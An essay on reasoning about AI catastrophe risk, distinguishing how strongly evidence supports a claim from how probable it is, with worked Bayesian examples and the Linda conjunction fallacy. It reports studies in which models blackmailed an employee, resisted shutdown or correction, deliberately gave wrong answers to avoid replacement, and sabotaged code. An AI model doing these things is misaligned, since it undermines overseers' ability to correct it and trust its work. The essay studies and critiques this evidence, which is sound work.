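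Anthropic's researchers acknowledged part of this problem. They conceded in their supplementary materials that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, as Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the scenarios as fictional ethical dilemmas. But the original researchers also warned that an artificial setting might lead them to *underestimate* how common such behaviour is in the real world.

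One of their results fits that warning. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in 55.1% of the trials where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. This is hard to explain if the model was playing along with an obvious test. But the researchers did not assign these statements at random, and whatever led the model to call a situation real might also have made blackmail more likely.

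The model's stated reasons are also uncertain evidence. *Thought Branches* (2025) inserted sentences into models' written reasoning and measured how the blackmail rate changed. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect, while sentences that identified the affair as leverage had a larger one. This weakens the case that a drive to survive caused the blackmail much more than it weakens the case that models can plan blackmail when their instructions and circumstances point towards it.

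### What the critics want to know

Summerfield and his co-authors, at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers recorded such combinations without asking how often apt ones would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

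Summerfield and colleagues complain that the AI research relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has unclear theoretical foundations, and describes its results in exaggerated, human terms. Anecdotes may be selected, since a reader does not know how many uneventful transcripts the researchers passed over. Without controls, a reader lacks half of the likelihood ratio, which is how likely the same behavior would be if the hypothesis were false. The critics note that models given contradictory instructions to finish a task and to shut down will sometimes fail to shut down. They suggest testing whether models waver in the same way when given conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If they do, failing to shut down is little evidence of a wish to survive.

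Summerfield and colleagues also observe that most of the papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon. The results could still be correct, but one set of assumptions about scenario design may have shaped many of them, so they should count for less than the same number of results from unconnected groups.

Anthropic's study tested many models and reported rates, so it can't be dismissed as an anecdote. The complaint that its scenarios were contrived is much stronger, because it concerns how often models without any dangerous tendency would have done the same thing.

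Defenders of anecdotes reply that a single case is enough when the concern is the worst that could happen. That is true when the question is whether a model *can* do something. One genuine transcript of blackmail refutes the claim that no model would ever attempt it, however many transcripts the researchers searched. It is much weaker evidence about how often models will do so in ordinary use, and even weaker evidence about a global catastrophe. The critics also reject the argument that catastrophic stakes justify a lower standard of evidence. High stakes affect what people should do about a risk, but they don't make it more probable.

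### What later tests add

Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including self-preservation and strategic deception. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The evidence on self-preservation came from two studies, which both used artificial crises and gave the models explicit goals. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, so they suspect that their sample overrepresents striking results. They add that even this sample did not support a stronger verdict.

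Newer experiments include some of the controls the critics asked for. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, tested 15 models in 142 scenarios where a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or report its own mistake. The agents resisted in some way in 26.4% of the 6,944 trials, and in 70% of those cases the person did not get the outcome they needed. The resistance rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so capable models need not resist often.

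The most informative results come from pairs of scenarios that differ in one respect. Agents taking a short knowledge test gave wrong answers on purpose in 24% of trials when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it had no such consequence. This comparison supports the hypothesis that a threat to the agent itself affects its behaviour. But in another pair, agents resisted a cost cut less often when it would remove them (51% of trials) than when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%). Without the second figure, a reader might have attributed the 51% to self-preservation.

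The 6,944 trials provide far fewer than 6,944 independent pieces of evidence. One model played every simulated person and generated the results of every tool the agents used, and the 12 scenarios Zhang and colleagues used to measure the effects of different pressures all follow the same storyline. Running those scenarios more often would give a more precise rate for them, but would not show whether agents behave the same way elsewhere.

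The published 2025 scenarios have become less useful as tests. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) ran them on newer models, which refused or hedged. The models may have become safer, or they may have learned how to respond to these particular stories, which have been public for a year. Good behaviour is probable on both explanations, so it is only weak evidence for one over the other.

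In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report four further kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. How far these case studies should raise anyone's P(doom) depends on how many other situations the researchers tried, and on whether the reader already expected such failures. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts much of the criticism of laboratory tests but still finds the results concerning, and turns to incidents outside the laboratory. These incidents avoid the problem of contrived scenarios but not the problem of selection, because people are more likely to publicise an alarming conversation with an AI system than an uneventful one.

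### Why expected evidence balances out

Before someone sees a piece of evidence, the average of their possible posteriors must equal their prior, if they weight each posterior by how probable they think it is. Suppose that a person's P(doom) is 5% and that a major safety test is about to take place. They think there is a 20% chance of an alarming result, which would raise their P(doom) to 17%, and an 80% chance of a reassuring one, which would lower it to 2%. The average is

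0.20 × 17% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.4% + 1.6% = 5%.

The 5% is the sum of a 3.4% chance of an alarming result followed by catastrophe and a 1.6% chance of a reassuring result followed by catastrophe. The test result will rule out one of these possibilities, but the total stays at 5% until the result is known.

People break this rule when they treat alarming results as evidence but ignore reassuring ones. If a reassuring result would leave this person at 5%, their average P(doom) after the test would be 7.4%, so they would expect to become more worried just by waiting for the result. Either their P(doom) should be higher today, or a reassuring result should lower it.

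The same arithmetic limits how much an expected event can change anyone's mind. If you were 90% sure that researchers would soon catch a model deceiving its users, seeing it happen could multiply your P(doom) by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A P(doom) of 10% could rise to about 11% at most. Shah could therefore find an example alarming and still have little reason to adopt a higher P(doom).

### Carlsmith on predictable updating

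The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to AI in 2023. He had noticed that people often become much more worried when an impressive new model appears, even if they expected it to be impressive, and he had done so himself. He thought this usually happened because people accept an argument in the abstract but do not feel its force until they see the system it describes.

Carlsmith distinguished the direction of a change from its average size. The person awaiting the safety test can reasonably be 80% sure that their P(doom) will fall, because the less likely rise would be larger. In his example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart". They would put P(doom) at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. Their P(doom) today should be 42%, and they should think it will probably rise to 50%. The mistake would be to say 10% today because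 GPT-6 seems remote, then jump to 50% when it proves scary smart, as they expected.

He also says that, in general, the chance that your probability will ever grow by a factor of *x* should be no more than 1/*x*. Someone at 1% should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Otherwise the possible rises alone would push their average future probability above 1%. The same limit applies to pessimists. Anyone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%, since that would multiply their probability of avoiding doom by 100.

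Carlsmith found that his own estimates failed this kind of check. In a report on AI risk, he had put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and that of people building the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. This implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems were built. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

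Some people can consistently expect to become more worried without being very worried now. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your risk will rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely but probably safe should expect their P(doom) to rise slightly as it approaches. This explains a small increase like the one from 8% to 10%, but it doesn't explain a jump to 50%.

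One objection is that a person's future reactions may be less reliable than their present ones. A nervous flyer knows that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but this is no reason to raise their estimate today. Carlsmith agrees that whether to trust one's future reactions is a matter of judgement. He tends to trust his future self about AI, because that self will have seen more, but someone who expects to be carried away by an impressive demonstration has reason not to.

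Another objection is that the rule describes an ideal reasoner who has already thought through every possibility. Real people keep only some of the considerations in mind at once, so their estimates can swing from day to day without new evidence, and they also discover mistakes in their earlier thinking. Carlsmith accepts this too, and warns against clinging to an old estimate just to seem consistent. If the old estimate was badly wrong, it is better to admit that and change it, even if such a change was improbable according to that estimate.

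The rule also doesn't show whose estimate is right. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 5% today, but expects to raise it to 50% if they see a certain model, which they think is likely to arrive. Their beliefs are inconsistent. They can fix this by raising their estimate now or by deciding that 50% would be an overreaction. Which they should do depends on how strong the evidence for catastrophe would be once the model existed.

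## Where AI risk debates run the two together

People who disagree about AI risk often accuse each other of confusing evidence for doom with a high probability of doom, but the mistake is less common than the accusation. In the best-known exchanges, people mostly distinguished the two and disagreed about a threshold, a condition or a policy. Some people do make the mistake, though, and one forecaster who reviewed his own figures raised his published P(doom) from 3.38% to 17.42%, mainly because he changed his method.

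### A warning from 1879

In 1879 the novelist George Eliot published a chapter in which a man called Theophrastus imagines machines that repair themselves, reproduce and finally replace humanity. Gross (2025) reprinted it on LessWrong, in *AI Doomerism in 1879*, because it anticipated today's worries well. Theophrastus calls the supposition "logical" but admits that nobody really holds the premises, and he doesn't predict that any of this will happen.

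A commenter whom others in the thread call Matthew saw a problem here for people who think doom is likely. He argued that if a Victorian novelist could foresee the core of their case, it cannot depend much on the technical details of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems.

Another commenter replied that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, but nobody would conclude that the Wright brothers' confidence had nothing to do with aerodynamics. Similarly, the commenter argued, the idea that something smarter than humans might displace them is simple and belongs among the hypotheses from the start. People can then use what they know about real AI systems to decide how far to raise or lower its probability. The commenter's own estimate had gone down moderately.

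Matthew replied that this defended only the possibility of doom, whereas "I am talking about what people claim is probable". He later called the pattern a *motte-and-bailey*, the tactic of making a bold claim, then retreating to a modest one that is easier to defend when challenged. Here the bold claim was that doom is more likely than not, and the modest one was that advanced AI could be dangerous. Matthew accepted the modest claim, and thought it needed as little evidence as the claim that aliens or large-scale human cloning could be dangerous.

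Some of the replies did little to answer him. One commenter compared AI to a bottle marked "poison", which people know not to drink from even if they know no chemistry. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how probable doom is. Another said that the old, simple argument that it seems dangerous to build minds vastly smarter than our own counted for more than any technical fact. In this commenter's view, details of present systems were about as useful for predicting a superintelligence as details of beetle neurons are for predicting whether a modern government will care about us. If that is right, the technical findings have likelihood ratios close to 1, and the case for doom rests mostly on the old argument. How probable that argument makes doom is still an open question.

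The commenter who had mentioned Leonardo eventually traced the disagreement to Matthew's use of "belief in AI doom" to mean a probability above 50%. His critic thought that an argument available in 1879 could reasonably take someone above 5%, but not above 50%, let alone 90%. So the two agreed that the old argument doesn't make doom likely, and had spent much of the exchange applying different thresholds. A motte-and-bailey also requires one person to make both claims, but this critic defended the modest claim and didn't believe the bold one.

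Matthew also suggested a way to tell what drives someone's belief. If abstract reasoning takes a person to 5%, and studying modern AI then takes them to 95%, he thought deep learning would be the main source of their concern. The second step is clearly larger in percentage points, but the two are much closer on the log-likelihood-ratio measure. If the person began at 0.1%, the first step is 1.7 and the second is 2.6 in base-10 logarithms.

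Garrett Baker pointed out another way for P(doom) to rise. Someone can believe, for reasons as old as Eliot's, that doom is very likely if AI soon matches people at almost all intellectual work, which is called artificial general intelligence (AGI). If they don't expect AGI soon, their P(doom) is low. Better benchmark scores can then raise their P(doom) by making early AGI seem more likely, without being evidence that AGI is dangerous. Suppose they put the chance of doom at 90% if AGI arrives by 2040 and at zero otherwise. If their probability of AGI by 2040 rises from 10% to 70%, their P(doom) rises from 9% to 63%.

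Matthew answered that it was always reasonable to expect AGI eventually, so its approach shouldn't make anyone more pessimistic. That is correct about the probability that AI *ever* causes a catastrophe, for someone who was already sure AGI would come, but wrong about the probability of a catastrophe by a fixed date.

In another discussion, a defender of the case for doom offered an extra premise to get from "possible" to "likely". If something can happen, some process steers towards it, and no process steers away from it, then it will probably happen on a reasonable timescale. On this premise, superintelligence will probably arrive, because engineers are trying to build it and nobody is effectively stopping them. A sceptic accepted this, but showed that similar reasoning favours survival. A superintelligence that spares humanity is physically possible, people are trying to build one, and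 nobody is trying to build one that kills everyone. The defender agreed that the case for doom needed many more steps.

### A title that claims near certainty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), do make the bold claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" means a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding. The title is a conditional, so someone could accept it and still have a low P(doom) if they expected governments to stop anyone from building such a system.

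The philosopher Will MacAskill reviewed the book critically. Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded at length in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MacAskill clarified his position in the comments. He considers the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high", for example 1% to 40%, and had given a range of 1–10% in an interview. Part of his disagreement with the authors may arise because his figures are for takeover in general and theirs are for what happens if someone builds superintelligence by current methods, but most of the disagreement is real.

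Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside AI models, put the difference in numbers. Commenting on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), a defence of the book, he took the book to claim a probability of death above 98%. He thought a figure above 20% was "highly defensible" but that nobody could justify 98% on a question this complex. Going from 20% to 98% would require multiplying the odds by 196.

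In Bensinger's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed tends to produce a mind with many internal drives, which happen to balance in the conditions of training. They say that today's models show signs of such conflicting and strange drives, and that developers' fixes hide problems without reaching their causes, so the problems return in new conditions, such as when a user switches to Portuguese. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore doing more than listing alarming facts and concluding that doom is nearly certain, which would confuse support with probability.

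These points support the expectation that a superintelligence would have goals nobody intended. Near certainty of catastrophe also requires ruling out the ways people might survive, which Soares and Bensinger try to do in the comments on Raemon's post. Soares doubts that a lot of work by weaker AI systems would add up to a solution, that finding a fault lets anyone fix it, or that people could tell whether a line of research was on the right track. He also thinks that whatever researchers learn from systems too weak to take over may fail on the first system strong enough to do so, when there is no second attempt. Bensinger adds that slower progress would help only as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. These claims all concern how likely survival is, so they bear directly on the absolute probability of catastrophe.

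Critics think the book overlooks too many ways to avoid catastrophe. One of them is Buck, whose 2020 post prompted Shah's rough calculation. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (the book's initials), he agrees with most of the book's explanation of why powerful AI systems might be misaligned, meaning that they would pursue goals their makers did not want. But he thinks the years before superintelligence will offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, so he accepts much of the book's evidence while giving takeover a far lower probability than the book does.

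Ryan Greenblatt, another critic, also accused the authors of a motte-and-bailey. He found it easy to defend the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with scaled-up versions of current methods and no better understanding. But he thought the authors wanted readers to accept that everyone will die on the present course unless there is a miracle or a long pause. He expects AI systems to do a huge amount of research before superintelligence exists, so the methods used then may not resemble today's. A commenter, Vaniver, was unimpressed, since future techniques might be worse. This dispute is over what would count as "anything like" current techniques, and both claims Greenblatt distinguished are claims of near certainty.

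Greenblatt and Soares also disagreed about the claim that "everyone dies". Greenblatt guessed that if AI took over, the chance of literally every human dying was about 30%. Soares thought the chance was higher, and he was also willing to count some other outcomes as death, such as an AI selling digital copies of people to aliens.

Reviewers sometimes leave it unclear whether they think the book's conclusion is improbable or its argument is weak. A review published by Lawfare calls the book's central thesis "unproven", because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. An unproven thesis can still have a probability of 90%, or of 1%. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained of premises that the book doesn't fully explain, which is a criticism of the argument but not of its conclusion. A commenter on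 *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to that review, explicitly separated the two. Even if she agreed with every conclusion in the book, she wrote, "I don't think that it presents a strong case for them". The conclusions could be highly probable on other grounds even if the book adds little support for them.

Bensinger came closest to using an argument for a weaker claim to defend the strong one. He listed several assumptions that he thought MacAskill's hopes depended on, and said it would be hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them together, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill replied, correctly, that this is not what the book argues for. But Bensinger was objecting to a race to build superintelligence, and a 10% chance of ruin may be enough to support that objection. He compared the race to putting your family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

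### "Unlikely" and "no evidence"

The opposite mistake is to conclude that there is no evidence for a claim because its probability is low. Shah still considered extinction by AI unlikely, at 10%, even after arguments had raised the odds more than a hundredfold.

In the exchange over MacAskill's review, this mistake took the form of misreading an opponent. Bensinger at first took MacAskill to be more or less asking governments to do nothing. In a later conversation, Buck told him that people at MIRI often hear "this argument for disaster overlooks something" as "everything is guaranteed to be fine". Buck thought MacAskill put the chance of AI takeover at perhaps 5% and considered this "a bad and overly large number". Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident. He had supposed that a person might call a risk "enormously important" while giving it a 1 in 10,000 chance. He still thought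 the review had played down MacAskill's worries.

In their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope deny that one family of arguments raises the probability of doom at all. This differs from claiming that doom is unlikely, since a person could agree with them and still think doom probable for other reasons.

According to counting arguments about AI, only a tiny fraction of the enormous number of possible minds, or possible goals for a mind to have, include any concern for people, so a mind that comes out of training will almost certainly lack it. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this to the creationist argument that evolution could not have produced a working protein because only one sequence in about 10^77 would work. But evolution does not draw sequences at random. Selection keeps what works, and working proteins resemble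 each other. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96% alike, so getting from one to the other takes few changes. AI developers don't draw minds at random either. They train on human writing, choose what to reward, and start from systems they have already studied.

The number of possible goals is the same whether training reliably produces well-behaved systems or reliably fails to. The count is therefore equally probable whether or not doom is coming, so its likelihood ratio is 1, which is what "no evidence" means here.

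A defender can reply that the count is meant to set the prior, not to serve as evidence. An objective Bayesian might set the prior by spreading belief evenly over the possible goals, but the result depends on how those goals are divided. The probability that an AI's goals include concern for people is one half if the only two categories are goals that include it and goals that don't, but one in a million if there are a million types and only one includes it. Choosing between these divisions requires some knowledge of what training tends to produce, and the prior then rests on that knowledge rather than on the count.

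Gyges believes that counting has always been the core of MIRI's case. The older texts he quotes lend him some support. One describes the preferences of a mature AI as "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours however people train it, which makes most sense as a comparison of the sizes of two sets. But the argument Bensinger gives also rests on the observation that current models have strange and conflicting drives even after developers have tried hard to make them behave normally. That observation would be less probable if training reliably instilled the intended goals, so it can be evidence. Critics who think it weak would be disputing its likelihood ratio.

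Gyges doesn't say that AI is safe, and he accepts that incautious developers could cause a disaster. Refuting a bad argument for doom lowers the probability of doom only for people who had relied on that argument.

### When a probability is mistaken for a Bayes factor

In 2025 a blogger assigned probabilities to eleven reasons why AI might not cause doom and combined them into a P(doom) of about 37.5%. This seemed too high to him, so he multiplied it by three "Bayes factors": 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, 0.2 because a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events) had given an average of 0.12%, and 0.6 because AI developers and government officials did not seem alarmed. The product of the three factors is 0.09, which reduced his estimate to 3.38%.

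One error is that he multiplied a probability by a Bayes factor, which should multiply odds. Multiplying odds of 0.6 by 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. The difference is much larger when the starting figure is high. Someone who began at 99% would end at 8.9% by his method, but at 90% if the same factors were applied to the odds. One of his readers noticed that his method could not have produced a final figure above 9%, whatever he concluded about the eleven reasons.

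A deeper problem with the factor of 0.2 is that the superforecasters' 0.12% is an absolute probability, which reflects their priors as well as everything they had learned, so it doesn't show how strong their evidence was. Similarly, if a friend tells you that her P(doom) is 10% and that her evidence is independent of yours, how you should update depends on what her probability was before she saw that evidence.

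| Her prior | Her figure now | Bayes factor of her evidence | Your P(doom), if it was 37.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 11 | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 37.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 1/9 | 6% |

The same 10% estimate can be a reason to become much more worried, much less worried, or neither. If she has the same evidence as you, you have already taken it into account, and only her judgement about what it shows is new.

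Trust in her judgement can't change everyone's odds by a fixed factor either. If you trusted the superforecasters completely, you would adopt their 0.12% wherever you had started. You would divide your odds by about 500 if you had started at 37.5%, but only by about 8 if you had started at 1%.

An opinion can still be evidence for a claim if people are more likely to hold it when the claim is true than when it is false. The blogger argued this way about the developers, saying they would be more likely to believe their work safe if it was safe than if it was dangerous. The strength of the superforecasters' estimate as evidence likewise depends on how much more often they would give a figure like 0.12% when no catastrophe is coming than when one is. Their record on elections and economic data is of only limited help in judging that.

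In 2026 he wrote that using Bayes factors in this way had been completely wrong. He dropped the factors for failed prophecies and for the calm of insiders, and replaced the one for superforecasters with an average. By then his own reasoning gave 42.22%. The superforecasters' latest median, for an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, was 0.88%. Giving them 60% of the weight, he got

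0.60 × 0.88% + 0.40 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Averaging at least treats both numbers as levels. It also clarifies his earlier method, because multiplying a probability by 0.2 is almost the same as averaging it with a figure near zero that has 80% of the weight. He himself remembered the 0.2 as an 80% weight.

The new method also involves arbitrary choices, and he admitted that he might have picked another weight or averaged on a logarithmic scale. With the same 60% weight, averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 4.9% instead of 17.4%. Averaging also gives the wrong answer when two people have separate evidence. If you and a friend each started at 1% and reached 10% from independent evidence, your combined evidence multiplies the odds by 121 and takes you both to 55%, while the average of your estimates is 10%.

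Most of the rise from 3.38% to 17.42% came from a change of method, as he acknowledged. The new method would have turned the old 37.5% into about 15.5%, so it accounts for roughly twelve of the fourteen points, and his higher estimate of the danger accounts for only about two. A reader who saw only the first and last figures might conclude that a year of alarming news had made doom five times as probable.

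### Likely, or worth acting on

A precaution is worth taking if the size of the harm, multiplied by how much the precaution lowers its probability, is greater than the burden of taking it. It can be worth taking even if the probability of harm is far below one half; people buy fire insurance, for example, without expecting a fire.

Several people in the dispute over the book said as much. MacAskill puts the risk in single-digit percentages or somewhat higher, and wants to try "everything and the kitchen sink", including ways to slow AI development. Nanda thought that a 20% risk would be enough to support many of the book's practical conclusions, and that it stated more confidence than it needed. Soares himself finds it strange for a developer to announce a 25% chance of killing everyone without adding that the world would be better off if someone stopped all AI developers. Bensinger told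 Buck that agreement on matters such as monitoring computing power mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or higher.

People move from "worth acting on" to "likely" when they infer someone's estimate of a risk from the policies that person supports. MacAskill described talking to a person who took the risk of AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered hopeless. A commenter doubted that anyone with that view takes the risk seriously at all. But someone can put the risk at 30% and still think a ban will never happen.

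MacAskill had asked how anyone could be so confident that present safety work will be insufficient, and the same commenter asked in reply how anyone could be confident that it will be sufficient. If neither confidence is justified, there is a strong argument for precautions, since people normally want good evidence that something is safe before they stake everyone's life on it. But this gives no reason to think doom is nearly certain, because a person who doesn't know whether the work will be enough should have a probability somewhere in the middle.

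The level of risk still matters for some decisions, because precautions can be dangerous too. MacAskill worries that putting AI development under tight central control could help a small group of people seize power. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of an AI takeover but add two percentage points to the risk of a human one. If the AI risk is 40%, the measure lowers the combined risk by 18 points. If the AI risk is 3%, the measure raises the combined risk by half a point. People who put the AI risk at 3% and people who put it at 40% can therefore agree that it deserves urgent action but disagree about a particular law.

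Overstating the probability of catastrophe also does harm. MacAskill fears that people told that only a decades-long international ban can save them will decide that nothing is worth doing. A sceptic of the doom argument described smart and caring people who had put their lives on hold because they expected superintelligence to kill them. As MacAskill said, such harms don't justify understating a risk that one believes to be high. They are still reasons not to say "likely" when one means "too likely to ignore".

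A few questions usually bring out which claim someone is making.

- **What was your probability before this, and what is it now?** The difference between the answers shows how far the evidence moved the speaker, and the second answer shows whether they think doom likely.
- **How probable was this finding if no catastrophe is coming?** Without some answer, the speaker has not yet shown that the finding supports anything.
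- **The probability of what, by when, and on what condition?** "If anyone builds it" and "by 2040" can each change a figure more than a year of news.
- **Would your estimate be the same if nobody had ever made this argument?** A person who says there is "no evidence" and answers yes is denying that the argument gives any support. One who answers no probably means that doom is unlikely.
- **Would you recommend the same thing if the probability were half as high?** If so, the speaker's case for acting doesn't depend on doom's being likely.

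## The conjunction fallacy as a confusion of support with probability

"A and B" can never be more probable than "A" alone, because A is true whenever A and B both are. People who judge the longer claim more probable commit the *conjunction fallacy*. According to one explanation, they judge how strongly the evidence supports each claim instead of how probable each claim is. Evidence can support "A and B" more strongly than it supports "A".

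### Linda the bank teller

The best-known example is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

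Most participants ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. Doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics did so almost as often (85%) as undergraduates who had taken none (89%). Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people notice that one statement includes the other.

| Version of the task | Share who still favoured the feminist bank teller |
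|---|---|
| 142 students choose the more probable of the two statements | 85% |
| 119 students rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 82% |
| 75 students do the same, but the shorter statement says "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| 60 students choose which statement they would bet on to win $10 | 56% |
| 64 graduate students with several statistics courses rate each statement | 36% |

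Another 58 students read two arguments, one for each answer. Only 35% preferred the correct argument, that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The rest preferred the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. One participant explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion," after accepting the conjunction rule.

When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda just a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. The error therefore depends on the description and how it relates to feminism. They argued that people judge probability by *representativeness*, or how well a person or event matches a typical example. They asked 88 other students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, and 85% put feminists first, feminist bank tellers second and bank tellers last. That ranking is fine as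 a judgement of resemblance, but people go wrong when they use it to rank probabilities.

Some psychologists doubt that participants made a mistake. They suggest that participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, "probable" to mean plausible, or "and" to mean something looser than it means in logic. Tentori (2021), in *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?*, reviews experiments that blocked these readings. Researchers added "bank teller and not a feminist" to the options, let people bet real money on future events, and reminded them that they would win only if both events happened. The fallacy became less common each time but remained widespread. In an experiment cited in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), however, a monetary incentive cut the rate from 58% to 33%. Misunderstanding and carelessness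 seem to account for part of the original 85%, but a substantial part still needs explaining.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman gave a similar problem to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

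The forecasters also gave a higher probability to a large rise in oil prices together with a 30% fall in American oil consumption (0.36%) than to the fall alone (0.22%). In a separate study, students gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people (3.1%) than to a flood anywhere in North America that drowned that many people (2.2%).

No forecaster saw both versions of a question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman call a difference between groups a conjunction *error*, and reserve *fallacy* for people who compare the two claims directly. The distinction matters because the first group may not have thought of Poland. If the second group's question reminded them of a realistic way for relations to break down, they had good reason to give a higher estimate, and the mistake was the first group's. Tversky and Kahneman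 come close to this idea when they suggest that the oil result was weaker because anyone who imagines a collapse in oil consumption will think of a price rise without being told.

A similar excuse is less convincing for Linda. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (2018) notes that the experimenters might know things about her that participants do not, so participants could take the mention of feminism as a hint that she is a feminist. But however strong the hint is, it cannot make her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and these participants saw both statements.

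### Better supported but less probable

Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, developed a suggestion by Sides and colleagues that people confuse probability with incremental confirmation. On their account, participants answer wrongly about probability because they are guided by a sound judgement of support.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of women Linda's age are bank tellers and a tenth of those are active feminists, so 0.2% of the women are both. Someone who reads the description might lower the probability that Linda is a bank teller to 1% and raise the probability that she is a feminist bank teller to 0.6%. The description halves the probability of the first claim and triples the probability of the second, but the second is still less probable.

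Crupi and his co-authors proved that this pattern does not depend on the numbers. Let H1 be the original claim, H2 the added one and E the evidence. Suppose that

1. E does not raise the probability of H1, and
2. E raises the probability of H2 for someone who takes H1 as given.

Then E supports "H1 and H2" more than it supports H1. If E counts against both, it counts less heavily against the conjunction.

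The theorem holds on d, r, l, Z and Carnap's measure, and also on the measure from the example of Ellen. Its conditions guarantee both of the comparisons that make these measures agree about which of two hypotheses gets more support:

- *If the claims are true.* By condition 2, the evidence is more probable given "H1 and H2" than given H1 alone.
- *If the claims are false.* "H1 and H2" is false whenever H1 is false, and also when H1 is true without H2. By condition 2, the evidence is less probable in those extra cases than it is given H1 in general. By condition 1, it is no more probable given H1 than given not-H1. The extra cases therefore bring the average down, so the evidence is less probable if "H1 and H2" is false than if H1 is false.

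The same thing can happen with forecasts of catastrophe. Suppose someone puts the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause at 5%, made up of 1 percentage point for catastrophes caused by AI and 4 for all others. A new piece of evidence has a probability of 0.6 if an AI-caused catastrophe is coming, 0.1 if another kind is coming, and 0.2 if none is. Its overall probability is

0.01 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.006 + 0.004 + 0.19 = 0.2.

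The probability of an AI-caused catastrophe rises to 0.006 / 0.2, or 3%, and that of any other catastrophe falls to 0.004 / 0.2, or 2%, so the total stays at 5%.

| | Catastrophe | Catastrophe caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 1% |
| Posterior | 5% | 3% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 0 | +2 |
| Posterior / prior | 1 | 3 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 3.06 |
| Z | 0 | 0.02 |

Both conditions of the theorem hold, because the evidence leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged and raises AI's share of it from 20% to 60%. On every measure of support, the evidence supports "catastrophe caused by AI" and is irrelevant to "catastrophe". Someone who reports support when asked about probability will therefore choose "catastrophe caused by AI", although it is less probable.

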